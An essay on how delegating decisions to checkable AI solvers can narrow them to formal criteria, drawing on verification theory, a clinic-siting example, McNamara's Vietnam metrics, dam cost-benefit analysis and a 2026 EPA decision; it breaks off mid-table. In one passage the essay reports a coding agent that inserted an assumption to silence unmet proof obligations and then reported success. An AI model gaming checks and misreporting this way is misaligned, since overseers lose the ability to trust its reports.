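# How delegating decisions to AI can narrow them to what can be checked

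## Delegating a decision by checking the answer

Verifiable delegation means giving a problem to a solver and accepting only answers that pass a check that does not depend on trusting the solver. The solver may be an employee, a contractor or an AI system. The check may be adding up a column of figures again, or running a small program that goes through a proof line by line. Auditors worked this way long before computers. AI systems have made the arrangement more attractive because an institution can now get fast and often excellent answers from a solver that nobody on its staff can vouch for.

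A check can only apply a formal criterion, which is a condition stated exactly enough for a procedure to determine whether it is met. Important decisions usually also depend on judgment-laden considerations, which are reasons that no agreed procedure can score or verify. An institution that wants to use an untrusted solver is therefore tempted to restate its decision until it can be checked, and it may lose these considerations in the process. This loss is called narrowing here. Critics of management by numbers have long complained of a similar problem, the McNamara fallacy, named after the American defence secretary of the Vietnam years.

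### Why some answers are easy to check

A sudoku can take an hour to solve because the solver has to try many candidates against constraints that interact. Checking a finished grid takes a minute or two because the checker only has to look for a repeated digit in each row, column and box.

In an example from the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP*, four hundred students want housing, the dormitory has a hundred places, and the Dean has listed pairs of students who must not both get in. The number of ways to pick a hundred students from four hundred exceeds the number of atoms in the known universe, so no computer will ever check them all. But if a coworker proposes a hundred names, a clerk can look up each of the 4,950 pairs they make in the Dean's list. The Conversation's *Millennium Prize* points out that timetables are similar, since it is hard in general to find one without clashes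 but easy to confirm that a given one has none.

Such problems belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For problems in the class P, a computer can also find an answer quickly. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and the Clay Mathematics Institute acknowledges that the apparent difficulty of finding answers may only reflect a lack of ingenuity among programmers. The clerk doesn't need a proof, because checking a list is easier than any method he has for producing one. He also doesn't need to trust his coworker, who may have used a brilliant algorithm or picked names at random. If the hundred names include no forbidden pair, the list meets the Dean's condition.

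Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, discusses the automated solvers that security analyses rely on. When a solver reports that some values meet a set of conditions, it can print those values for anyone to check. But an answer of "unsatisfiable" (for example, that no attack path into a network exists) or "optimal" comes with no such evidence. A certificate provides evidence by recording the reasoning in a form that a small checker can follow.

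One of Philipp's examples shows how this works. Take two unknowns, x and y, each true or false, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

The certificate that nothing satisfies all four conditions has two steps. If x is false, condition 1 forces y to be true and condition 2 fails, so x must be true. With x true, condition 3 forces y to be true and condition 4 fails. Each step lists the conditions it uses, in order, so the checker never has to search. The distrust of solvers that motivates this checking has some basis, since Philipp found soundness defects in five of them, including z3, which the program verifier Verus relies on for its verdicts.

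Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle do the same job for mathematics in general. An AI system may well write a wrong proof, as Cook says in *Automation and Validation*, but the proof assistant will reject it.

For other tasks, checking an answer is as much work as producing it, or more. Verifying the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Both examples come from AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*.

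People disagree about how often checking an answer is easier than producing one, most visibly Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, two researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). Christiano holds that checking is much easier in virtually every field. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea that he could never have had. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, suspects that most of the goods in his house are bad in ways he would have paid to avoid, had he known what to look for. One reader replied that Christiano's claim is comparative, and that judging a product can be hard and still take less work than making one of the same quality. That seems fair, but Wentworth makes another point that matters more for narrowing. He cannot write down the condition that a refrigerator must meet to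 be the best one for him, so he has no check to run for that question.

### Verifier's law

Wei turned the gap between solving and checking into a forecast. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task rises in proportion to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five conditions:

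1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once.
4. Low noise: the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: solutions to one problem can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail.

The reasoning is based on how reinforcement learning works. A system makes many attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Where the five conditions hold, scores are plentiful and mostly accurate, so the system learns a lot from each round of training. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions and keeps improving on those that score best. It suits problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons.

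Wei's evidence is too limited to justify calling this a "law". It is mainly that most AI benchmarks so far have been easy to verify and that AI systems have solved them. He also remarks that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The record of benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about tasks that nobody could turn into a benchmark. Still, the direction of the claim is plausible, and some measurements support its premise that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on most of the search benchmark tasks it covers, AI models needed fewer tool calls to verify answers than to find them, and that the difference grew with difficulty.

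If Wei is even roughly right, institutions will find AI strongest where they can check its work, and they will want to make more of their work checkable. One way is to build a better check for the same question. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of test cases for a piece of code, where somebody does the hard thinking in advance and checking is easy afterwards. The other way is to change the question to one that already has a check. This is quicker and costs less, and people who don't look closely won't see the difference.

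### Siting a clinic

Suppose a health authority asks an AI system to recommend a site for a clinic in a district where many residents distrust officials. The authority has no particular reason to trust the system. It can check land prices against the public register and travel times against a road map, but it cannot check whether the residents will come.

The full criterion, everything the authority has reason to care about in the decision, includes all of these. Scored out of ten, the sites look like this:

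| Site | Cost and travel time (checkable) | Expected use by residents (judged) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| D | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

No agreed procedure produces the judged column, which is the whole difficulty. Here the numbers represent the private estimate of a nurse who has worked in the district for twenty years. She may well be right, but she could not prove her 7 to someone who doubted it, and neither could an AI system that gave the same figure.

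Among A, B and C, A has the highest checkable score, but B has the highest sum. B also stays ahead when the two columns have unequal weights, as long as a point of expected use counts for more than 0.4 and less than 2 points of cost and travel time. A would be the right choice only if the authority cared very little about whether anyone used its clinic.

Now suppose the authority gets a stronger solver, which searches more of the map and finds D, an empty floor in the police barracks. D is rent-free and next to the main crossroads, but residents would be less willing to take a sick child there than anywhere else. The stronger solver leads to a worse decision, because D does better on the check than any other site but is the worst of the four overall.

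Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, explain mathematically why this happens. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only J of them (J < L), and all the attributes draw on limited resources. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

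The theorem assumes that the attributes compete. If the cheapest central plot had belonged to a well-liked school, the check would have led to a good site by luck. Even when the unmentioned attributes are driven to their minimum, people do not always end up worse off than before, as the philosopher Sven Neth shows in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He takes two goods, x and y, whose total value is x + y, where 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. Pushing x as high as possible drives y to zero and gives a total of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. Similarly, a health authority that used to place its clinics as political favours might do better with a narrow check than it did without one.

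The worry about empty clinics has a basis in fact. Planners typically put health facilities where they can serve the surrounding population efficiently, but people sometimes go elsewhere, as Yao and Agadjanian (2018) observe in *Bypassing health facilities in rural Mozambique*. In Hawassa, in southern Ethiopia, 282 of 535 caregivers of feverish children had a primary-care facility nearer than the one they went to first, according to *Timely health care seeking and first source of care*. Of the 64 who passed over a nearer facility for a higher-level hospital, 31.2 per cent gave lack of trust as a reason, and slightly more named a lack of skilled staff. In China, people who distrusted clinics had 1.81 times the odds of going to a hospital for a cold and 2.42 times the odds for a headache, according to the survey behind *Does distrust in providers affect health-care utilization in China?*. In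 Laos, however, *Trust in healthcare* reports only a weak link between trust and pregnant women's choices about antenatal care, and suggests that the availability of providers may matter more.

These surveys show associations. Together they suggest that distrust keeps most people away from some clinics and hardly affects others, and that one has to know the place to say which. Estimating expected use therefore takes judgment, although the attendance register will show the true answer a few years after the clinic opens. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses the term "ideally verifiable" for tasks where the question alone does not settle the answer but some further information would. Expected use fits this category, but the further information arrives only after the money has been spent.

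### What counts as narrowing

Narrowing means restating a decision so that only its formal criteria count, without anyone having decided that the other criteria are unimportant. At the health authority, an official might ask the AI system to "minimise cost and average travel time" because her office can verify both. She does not think that trust is irrelevant, and nobody tells her to leave it out. The board would then receive a ranked list with evidence that every figure is correct, but the ranking would not take trust into account.

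Site D is as cheap and as central as the solver said, and the fault lies in the question, which the authority had already changed. The solver was not gaming the check, which would mean satisfying it in a way that defeats its purpose. A solver that gamed the clinic check would falsify the travel times, or choose a plot that is cheap only because the access road is in another budget. Philipp describes a coding agent that did game its check by inserting an assumption to silence the proof obligations it could not meet, then reporting success. The usual cure for gaming is a tighter check, but that does nothing when the question is wrong. Philipp freezes each specification after review so that the agents cannot weaken it, but acknowledges that this does not make it correct, because people can freeze a wrong one. A verified guarantee can be of little use even when nobody has cheated. Cook, who did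 some work for Amazon's drone program, came across formally verified collision-avoidance software whose guarantee held for two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude.

Over-trust in machines is nearly the opposite of narrowing a decision to what can be checked. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to spend verifying the result. In this model, small changes in the ability of the worker or the AI can abruptly switch the worker between doing the task alone, delegating it with verification, and delegating it without verification. People who over-trust delegate without verification and accept what they should have examined, whereas narrowing happens to people who do verify. Telling them to trust the machine less and check more could make the narrowing worse, because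 it gives them another reason to leave out whatever they cannot check.

Deliberate simplification is different. Suppose the board discusses the residents' distrust, concludes that nobody can estimate its effect, and decides to choose on cost and travel time and spend the savings on outreach. This may be a mistake, but the board has considered the distrust, is answerable for setting it aside, and can reopen the matter if attendance is low. Institutions have to simplify, and Neth grants that a partial measure lets people decide when the full value is too complicated to measure. A rule about what to delegate can also be a deliberate simplification. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) sensibly reserves direct checking of outcomes for tasks with high verifiability and low subjectivity. The pressure to narrow the decision begins when an institution wants to delegate a task that does not fit that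 description, or when it adopts a method such as contract-first decomposition, which splits a task until every part can be checked.

Narrowing is harmful when it leaves out something that would have changed the choice and nobody decided to leave it out. If residents were equally likely to use all four sites, leaving trust out of the request would not have changed the choice. Checking whether an omission mattered requires making the decision again with the missing judgment included, at least roughly, as with the range of weights that kept B ranked first. Checking whether someone decided on the omission requires meeting minutes, a memo or a person who will take responsibility for the choice. A board member's recollection that everyone had considered the matter is weak evidence if it comes after the clinic has stood empty for a year.

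## Measuring progress in the Vietnam War

Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company, was American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to February 1968. In those years the United States went from advising South Vietnam's army to fighting a large war on its side, against North Vietnam and the guerrillas of the National Liberation Front (the "Viet Cong"). Unlike a conventional war, this one had no front line that McNamara could follow on a map, so he had to rely on reports, and he had reason to doubt many of them. American officers were reporting on their own operations, and much of what they knew about the countryside came from Vietnamese officials whom they distrusted.

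He asked for numbers. Comparing this month's figure with last month's doesn't show whether either is true, but numbers look checkable because anyone can make that comparison.

### Body counts

*U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) identifies two policies at the centre of the American effort from 1965 to 1967. Pacification meant bringing the villages under the Saigon government's control. Attrition meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. The best-known measure of attrition is the body count, the number of enemy dead that a unit reported after a fight.

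Jono, in *The McNamara Fallacy*, grants that if inflicting damage wins wars, measures of damage should be decent proxies for progress. By that reasoning, the body count was a reasonable measure if attrition was the right strategy. But the units that did the fighting also supplied the figures, and many officers believed that these were often too high. Even an accurate count of bodies could overstate the number of enemy soldiers killed. Belcher, in *Sensing, Territory, Population*, describes a form of gaming in which peasants were killed indiscriminately, whether or not they were suspected guerrillas, to achieve a body count. The killing also failed to win the villagers over and very likely turned some of them against Saigon. The count and the villagers' goodwill therefore competed, as the attributes do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the reports included only the count.

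The historian David Marr, whom Belcher quotes, saw what this did to intelligence work when he was a Marine officer in the Mekong Delta. His colonel wanted to know which village the enemy was in, whether the enemy had guns big enough to force aircraft above 1,500 feet, and what the weather would be like the next day. He had no interest in the guerrillas' political organisation, their relations with the local people or their reasons for fighting. Marr published this first-hand account in 1985, some twenty years later. The colonel's questions were sensible for someone about to send out aircraft, but they were a poor basis for judging who was winning.

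### How a hamlet got its grade

In October 1966 McNamara asked the CIA to design a computerised system for measuring progress in the countryside. According to Belcher, a paper system that the Marines had developed the year before had impressed him. It covered "intangible" matters such as villagers' attitudes to the central government, and McNamara wanted something similar for every hamlet, a small settlement within a Vietnamese village. The resulting Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) started in January 1967 and eventually rated more than 11,000 hamlets every month, producing about 132,000 ratings a year.

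The rating passed through several hands:

1. An American military adviser in each district collected information about its hamlets. He visited some himself, but he usually spoke little Vietnamese and relied heavily on local officials and interpreters.
2. Every month he filled in a worksheet for each hamlet. The first version had eighteen items, half on security and half on development, and he graded each against a standard description.
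3. Advisers at the provincial level reviewed the worksheets and sent them to Saigon.
4. Staff in Saigon entered the grades into a computer, which produced monthly statistics on how much of the population the government controlled, and maps of which side held which hamlet.

Warnock (2019), in *Bill Warnock’s War Story # 6*, recalls completing the report for Kien Thien district during the North Vietnamese offensive of 1972, when the report was quarterly. Grades ran from A, for a secure hamlet, to E, for one that the Viet Cong basically controlled. His account is a good source on the form but less reliable on its history, since he says the system started under President Nixon, who took office two years after it began.

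In later versions, the adviser answered set questions and the computer worked out the grade. *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, an online collection of the system's manuals, lists a program called "Bayesian Score". Bayesian scoring starts with a probability for each possible grade and revises it with every answer. In an example with invented figures, a hamlet is equally likely to deserve a B or a D. The adviser answers that the hamlet chief sleeps at home, which is true of 80 per cent of B hamlets and 20 per cent of D hamlets, so the odds on a B rise to 4 to 1. He also answers that armed guerrillas came during the month, which is true of 30 per cent of B hamlets and 60 per cent of D hamlets. That halves the odds to 2 to 1, or a two-thirds probability of a B.

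Anyone can check this arithmetic, but nobody had a list of the hamlets' true grades, so the percentages had to rest on somebody's judgment. The new method moved judgment from the district adviser to whoever set the percentages, which made the judgment harder to see.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much the scores affected. Belcher holds that analysis of the ratings shaped military operations and development aid in the hamlets. Pool, Fowler and colleagues examined the system in its first year in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), and thought that corps, province and district staffs would not use the data for management until Saigon sent it back in a more intelligible form. So early on, the scores probably mattered most to people far from the hamlets. The war's managers, the press and the anti-war movement also argued over the scores, and Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*,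 calls the system "highly controversial at the time".

### Whether the grades were any good

Pool and colleagues worked for the Simulmatics Corporation, which the Army hired because the company had no part in running the system. They visited forty district teams, and students from Saigon University interviewed residents in the hamlets. The researchers then compared each adviser's ratings with those of a resident, the hamlet chief and their own analysts.

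Pool and colleagues found the security ratings reasonably reliable. It was less clear that different observers would agree on the development ratings, which covered matters such as the local economy. Some individual items seemed too unreliable to use for judging a single hamlet. Advisers who knew Vietnamese gave more reliable ratings overall. The researchers also checked whether advisers raised their grades to look successful and whether grades drifted upwards over a tour of duty, and found no sign of either.

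This is fairly good evidence that the early grades were honest, but weaker evidence that they were right, as the researchers acknowledged. They were testing reliability, meaning whether different observers agree. To test validity, they would have had to compare the grades with the true state of pacification, and they had no independent standard for that. If a village hid its sympathies from all outsiders, the adviser and the analysts could agree on a B and both be wrong. The fieldwork also began in August 1967, so it cannot show how honest advisers remained later in the war.

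Pool and colleagues recommended putting an asterisk beside grades that advisers changed because they had come to understand a hamlet better, although nothing had happened there. Without the asterisk, a reader in Saigon could mistake the correction for progress in the war. They also recommended five or six detailed case studies of hamlets, to find out whether advisers filling in the form were missing something about development.

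### Three stories about McNamara

Critics who say that McNamara shut out judgment usually tell one of three stories, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first story dates from early 1962, when McNamara was drawing up a list of measures for following the war. Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience in Vietnam, told him to add an "x-factor". McNamara wrote it down in pencil and asked what it meant. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural people, McNamara erased it and remarked sarcastically that he couldn't measure that. The story is an almost too neat example of someone dropping a consideration because it requires judgment. It comes from *Why Vietnam Matters*, a memoir by Lansdale's former colleague Rufus Phillips, published in 2008. Something like it may well have happened, but a memoir published 46 years later is weak evidence for details such as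 the pencil and the erasing.

The journalist David Halberstam tells the other two in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972). In 1964 Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA officer who knew Asia well, was briefing McNamara every week. After many requests for more figures, he told McNamara that he thought most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than people expected. McNamara nodded curtly and never asked him for another briefing. Halberstam was not in the room, so he heard this from someone else. Even if every detail is correct, he is inferring why the briefings stopped.

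In 1965, at Danang, a Marine colonel was explaining the local situation over a model of the terrain when McNamara interrupted and restated it all in numbers. The colonel understood and gave the rest of his briefing in percentages. Jack Raymond, a *New York Times* reporter, found this so funny that he had to go outside. When Raymond later tried to discuss how bad things were around Danang, McNamara instead praised the colonel as one of the finest officers he had ever met.

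This account is the best supported of the three, because it names a witness and the event happened in front of other people. It also best shows how narrowing spreads. McNamara made clear which kind of briefing he admired, so an ambitious officer could learn to avoid what he could not count without being forbidden to discuss it. However, Halberstam does not report what the colonel left out when he changed his terms, and it may have been very little.

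The origin of the HES complicates all three stories. McNamara may have erased the villagers' feelings from his list in 1962, but in 1966 he asked for a system modeled on a Marine report that included villagers' attitudes. If he did erase them, perhaps he later changed his mind about whether they mattered, or only about whether he could measure them.

### Yankelovich's four steps

The social scientist Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. Zornow (1971), in *The Meaning of Marketing*, addressed the same club that day, which supports the date. A magazine printed the passage a month later, and Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces it from there. Later writers often put it in 1972, as a MetaFilter post called *The McNamara Fallacy* (2018) does. Yankelovich described four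 steps and passed a verdict on each:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure. This is fine as far as it goes.
2. Disregard what is not easy to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. This is "artificial and misleading".
3. Presume that what is not easy to measure is not very important. This is "blindness".
4. Say that what is not easy to measure does not exist. This is "suicide".

Yankelovich's subject was marketing. According to Jono, he had done research on small cars for Ford in McNamara's time, covering both statistics and what small cars meant to people. As the research passed through the company, the findings about meaning dropped out and the less important demographic figures stayed in. Yankelovich was there, which makes him a better witness than Halberstam, though he also had an interest in the part of his work that Ford discarded. He took care to praise McNamara as brilliant and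 dedicated.

The Vietnam record clearly supports the first step. Units could count bodies, so they counted them. The record also supports both forms of the second step, since Marr's colonel disregarded village politics and the HES gave it a grade. Whether that grade was arbitrary depends on the item. Pool and colleagues found the security ratings reasonably reliable but had doubts about the development ratings.

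The third step is a claim about what somebody believed, and there is little evidence for it. The Lansdale and Danang stories suggest that McNamara gave little weight to what he could not count, but his request of October 1966 suggests the opposite.

Nothing in this record supports the fourth step. Even in Phillips's account, McNamara says only that he cannot measure the villagers' feelings, not that they have none.

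Decisions can narrow without the last two steps. Like the official siting the clinic, an officer can believe that villagers' loyalty matters a great deal and still leave it out of his report to his superior because the form has no place for it.

### The defence of systems analysis

McNamara's Pentagon was known for systems analysis, a method closely related to cost-benefit analysis that compares the costs and effects of different ways to reach a goal. Alain Enthoven, who headed the systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the method in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They argued that their office had little part in running the war, and that the war suffered from too little analysis rather than too much.

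They were defending their own work, but much of the record supports them. Military units produced the body counts, and advisers under the military command in Saigon produced the hamlet grades. However, the US National Archives guide *Hamlet Evaluation System Files (HAMLA), 1967-1969* attributes the creation of the HES to the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Program Analysis and Evaluation, the later title of Enthoven's post. That fits poorly with Belcher's account, in which the CIA and outside contractors designed it. Enthoven's analysts studied pacification and the air war, but they did not direct the war. The defence is stronger for the analysts than for McNamara, who could misuse figures without their help.

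Even Belcher, who is critical of the system, notes that its designers also hoped standard ratings would limit the effect of American prejudice. A 1964 study of the advisers had found many of them willing to call the Vietnamese lazy or devious. Without standard ratings, assessments would often have relied on the judgment of men who could not speak to the villagers and thought badly of them.

Later researchers have found the hamlet data useful too. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* uses them to show that killings of civilians depended on how much control each side had over a place, as existing theories of civil war predict. Random grades would probably not produce this pattern. The result would be stronger if different observers had reported killings and control, since an adviser who heard of a murder might have lowered the hamlet's security grade because of it.

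### Counting, false counts and omissions

This history reflects fairly well on counting itself. The HES was expensive and crude, but its security grades were informative, and the people who tested it were candid about its limits.

False counts did more damage, mainly in the body counts, which the people reporting them had both the motive and the means to inflate. Better auditing would have helped with the false counts but not with the omission. Even if every reported body had been an enemy soldier's, McNamara could not have learned from the total whether the other side could replace its losses, or whether the villagers would support Saigon once the Americans had left. An accurate count might even have made matters worse by giving him more confidence in the wrong measure.

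The omission therefore looks like the deeper fault, at least for the body counts. It is much harder to show that it changed the course of the war, because McNamara and the presidents he served might have made the same choices even if they had given due weight to the villagers' loyalties. They had other reasons to keep fighting, including the fear of being seen to lose. If Halberstam is right, FitzGerald's warning was available in 1964, and it contained no numbers to check.

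## Cost-benefit analysis of dams and air-pollution rules

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on each good and bad effect of a project and compares the totals. Outsiders can check much more of it than they could of a hamlet grade, since anyone can look up the price of cement and redo the addition. American engineers developed the method for dams and levees about two decades before McNamara's analysts applied a related method to weapons. The engineers did so largely because other people had stopped taking their word.

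### Why Army engineers turned to calculation

The US Army Corps of Engineers builds flood defences, harbours and canals. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter uses its history to argue that officials rely on calculation when their authority is weak. Experts can give an opinion if everybody accepts their judgment, but if they face suspicion they need a procedure that would produce the same answer whoever used it.

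Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* finds that early in the twentieth century people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardise its methods. The National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) reports that Congress told the Corps in 1927 to study every major river basin, and that the Corps used rough figures for benefits and costs to impose some discipline on its expanding programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 made the comparison compulsory by requiring that benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed costs. Porter calls the act a heroic effort by Congress to control its own bad habits. Every member wanted a dam at home, and the required calculation gave the other members a reason to refuse.

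Around 1940, utility companies and railroads began to attack the Corps's figures. Its engineers relied on craft knowledge that was hard to explain to outsiders. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes that American politicians and rival agencies could challenge such knowledge more easily than their counterparts in France or Britain. So the Corps needed rules. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, points out that engineers were practising cost-benefit analysis before economists joined in. The engineers were answering critics, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has since argued that having to justify oneself to outsiders can change the reasons an expert acts on.

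The critics had a point, because an agency that builds dams has an interest in finding them worthwhile. But the demand for figures also affected which benefits the engineers took up. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Gilbert F. White*, the geographer recalls that engineers would praise a planning approach he favoured but hold back from trying it. They were much quicker to count recreation once a 1965 law allowed it. He says they needed only figures for "user days" and an economist to tally them. User days count visits to the lake but don't account for the people who lived in the valley before the lake existed.

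### The Orme Dam

In 1947 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the West, proposed a dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in central Arizona. High Country News recounts that the government had settled a community of Yavapai in 1903 at Fort McDowell, a former army post next to the site. Congress approved the Orme Dam in 1968 as part of a larger water project. Its reservoir would have covered about 15,000 acres, roughly half of the Yavapai reservation, and the residents would have had to leave. In 1976 they voted by about two to one against selling the land.

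In *The Struggle for Water* (1998), the sociologist Wendy Espeland follows three groups in the dispute: older Bureau engineers committed to the dam, younger employees committed to "rational choice" methods, and the Yavapai. A 1969 law required the Bureau to prepare an environmental impact statement, and the Bureau adopted a formal decision framework to do so. Such frameworks list the effects of each plan and put them in comparable terms, so that officials can weigh a gain in one effect against a loss in another.

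The Bureau's analysis therefore included the Yavapai's attachment to their land as one social effect beside water supply, flood control and cost. That was probably more consideration than the older engineers would have given it. But the Yavapai objected to the comparison itself, because putting a loss and a gain on the same scale implies that a large enough gain makes up for the loss. They did not accept that any amount of water or money could make up for losing their ancestral home, which was part of who they were. Espeland argues in *Legally Mediated Identity* that when the law represents a group's interests, it may also define what sort of people hold them. In this case, the law defined the Yavapai as owners of an asset who were holding out for compensation.

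In the clinic, the official left trust out of her request. This case is closer to the second of Yankelovich's four steps, giving an arbitrary number to what is hard to measure, but the Yavapai would have objected to an accurate number too. The residents voted on one particular sale in 1976, so their vote can't settle whether they would have refused any price or, as an economist might argue, the offer was just too low. Still, people have some things they would not sell at any price, and a method that assumes otherwise will misdescribe them.

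In 1981 the Interior Secretary, James Watt, chose a plan without the Orme Dam. *Lessons learned from a small native American community* (Espeland, 2002) calls the decision a great political victory for the residents, and *Waters Resist* (Cooper, 2020) likewise emphasizes forty years of Yavapai resistance. But the analysts also helped. McCool's review of *The Struggle for Water* credits the defeat of the dam to a small tribe together with "an alienated group of number-crunching bureaucrats". The older engineers had taken the dam's merits on faith, whereas a formal comparison required weighing it against other plans. The comparison probably helped to save the Yavapai's land, even though they found the method insulting, but one case can't show how much it contributed.

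### Tribe's soft variables

Laurence Tribe, then an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, gave the general complaint its best-known form. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), he was attacking a proposal by two authors, Finkelstein and Fairley, that jurors should combine evidence with Bayes' theorem, the same rule that later scored hamlets. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People with a powerful formal method are tempted to feed it whatever it can digest most easily.
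2. Factors that are easy to quantify are therefore more likely to enter the calculation than "soft" ones.
3. The result looks accurate and complete, although it is neither.
4. People who have to combine an impressive figure with vaguer considerations give the figure too much weight.
5. So a decision with some important factors quantified may go wrong more often than a decision with none quantified.

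His evidence comes from Finkelstein and Fairley's own example. Someone has stabbed a woman, and the palm print on the knife matches her boyfriend's, as it would match one person in a thousand. Before hearing about the print, a juror thinks it 25 per cent likely that the boyfriend did it, or odds of 1 to 3. The print multiplies those odds by a thousand, which raises the probability of guilt to 99.7 per cent.

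This assumes that a guilty boyfriend would certainly have left a print and that an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence. But a killer may wear gloves, and somebody may have framed the boyfriend. Tribe assigns each possibility a 10 per cent chance. The print is 90 per cent likely if the boyfriend is guilty and about 10 per cent likely if he is innocent, so finding it multiplies the odds of guilt by only about nine, and the probability of guilt falls to 75 per cent. Tribe had no evidence for either 10 per cent figure, and neither would a juror. He suspects that the two authors, one of whom taught statistical theory, overlooked a frame-up because it was hard to fit into the formula.

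The example supports the second and third steps well. The fourth, on which the conclusion depends, is a psychological claim that Tribe finds obvious and does not test. He concedes in a footnote that a professional body with time and training might overcome the tendency, which matters here because regulators, unlike juries, are such a body. In another footnote he reports the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's remark that it took mathematics to show how far the frame-up distorted the answer.

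Tribe softened his position in *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees* (1974), an essay named after the roughly 900 artificial trees and shrubs that Los Angeles County decided to plant along a boulevard. He now wrote that an intelligent official could use the techniques of policy analysis to serve intangible concerns. But analysts usually work for one side of a dispute, and their clients want a result that looks objective, so analysts are under constant pressure to leave out whatever cannot be expressed in the common measure.

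Defenders of pricing reply that if an agency approves a rule when its benefits exceed its costs, an effect without a price adds nothing to either total. An official who declines to price a human life because life is beyond price may end up counting it as worth nothing, whereas even a crude estimate would give it some weight.

### The EPA stops pricing cleaner air

A January 2026 decision by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a test of this reply. For decades the agency had estimated how many deaths and illnesses an air-pollution rule would prevent and had put a dollar value on preventing them. For deaths it used the "value of a statistical life", which is calculated from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* gives an example: if people will pay $10 on average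 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 times 100,000, or $1 million. Most of the priced benefits came from reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5).

On 12 January, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency released its analysis of a new rule for gas turbines. In that document, EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), the agency states that it "is no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" and will not resume until it has enough confidence in its models. It gives several reasons:

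- Its earlier single figures gave the public a false sense of precision.
- A shortcut called "benefit per ton" applied one national average to every ton of pollution, although the harm depends on the local weather and on how many people live nearby.
- Now that the air is cleaner, more of the estimated benefits come from reductions at low concentrations, where the effects are less certain.

These worries are reasonable, and the first is close to Tribe's third step. But Tribe was warning against quantifying some factors and leaving out others, and the agency then did this by keeping the industry's costs in dollars and describing the health effects in words.

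Resources for the Future, a research institute whose economists have long worked on such estimates and so have a stake in them, disputes each reason. It argues that EPA had for decades published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its central figures, and that expert panels have mostly found no safe threshold for fine particles. It also notes that cost estimates are uncertain, and that EPA gave this only a few lines. That last point seems decisive, because uncertainty could justify wider ranges for both costs and benefits, but it can't explain removing the dollar figures for benefits alone. Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under President Biden, made a similar suggestion about ranges to Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*.

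The agency's figures for the turbine rule show the effect. The rule tightens the limits on nitrogen oxides, which help to form both ozone and fine particles, for some turbines and loosens them for certain large, efficient ones that save fuel. Nobody knows how many of the efficient turbines companies will build, so EPA worked out two cases. Adding up its yearly figures to 2032 gives this:

| Efficient turbines built every five years | Net saving to industry | Change in nitrogen oxides |
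|---|---|---|
| 2 | $33.8 million | 765 tons less |
| 4 | $87.0 million | 220 tons more |

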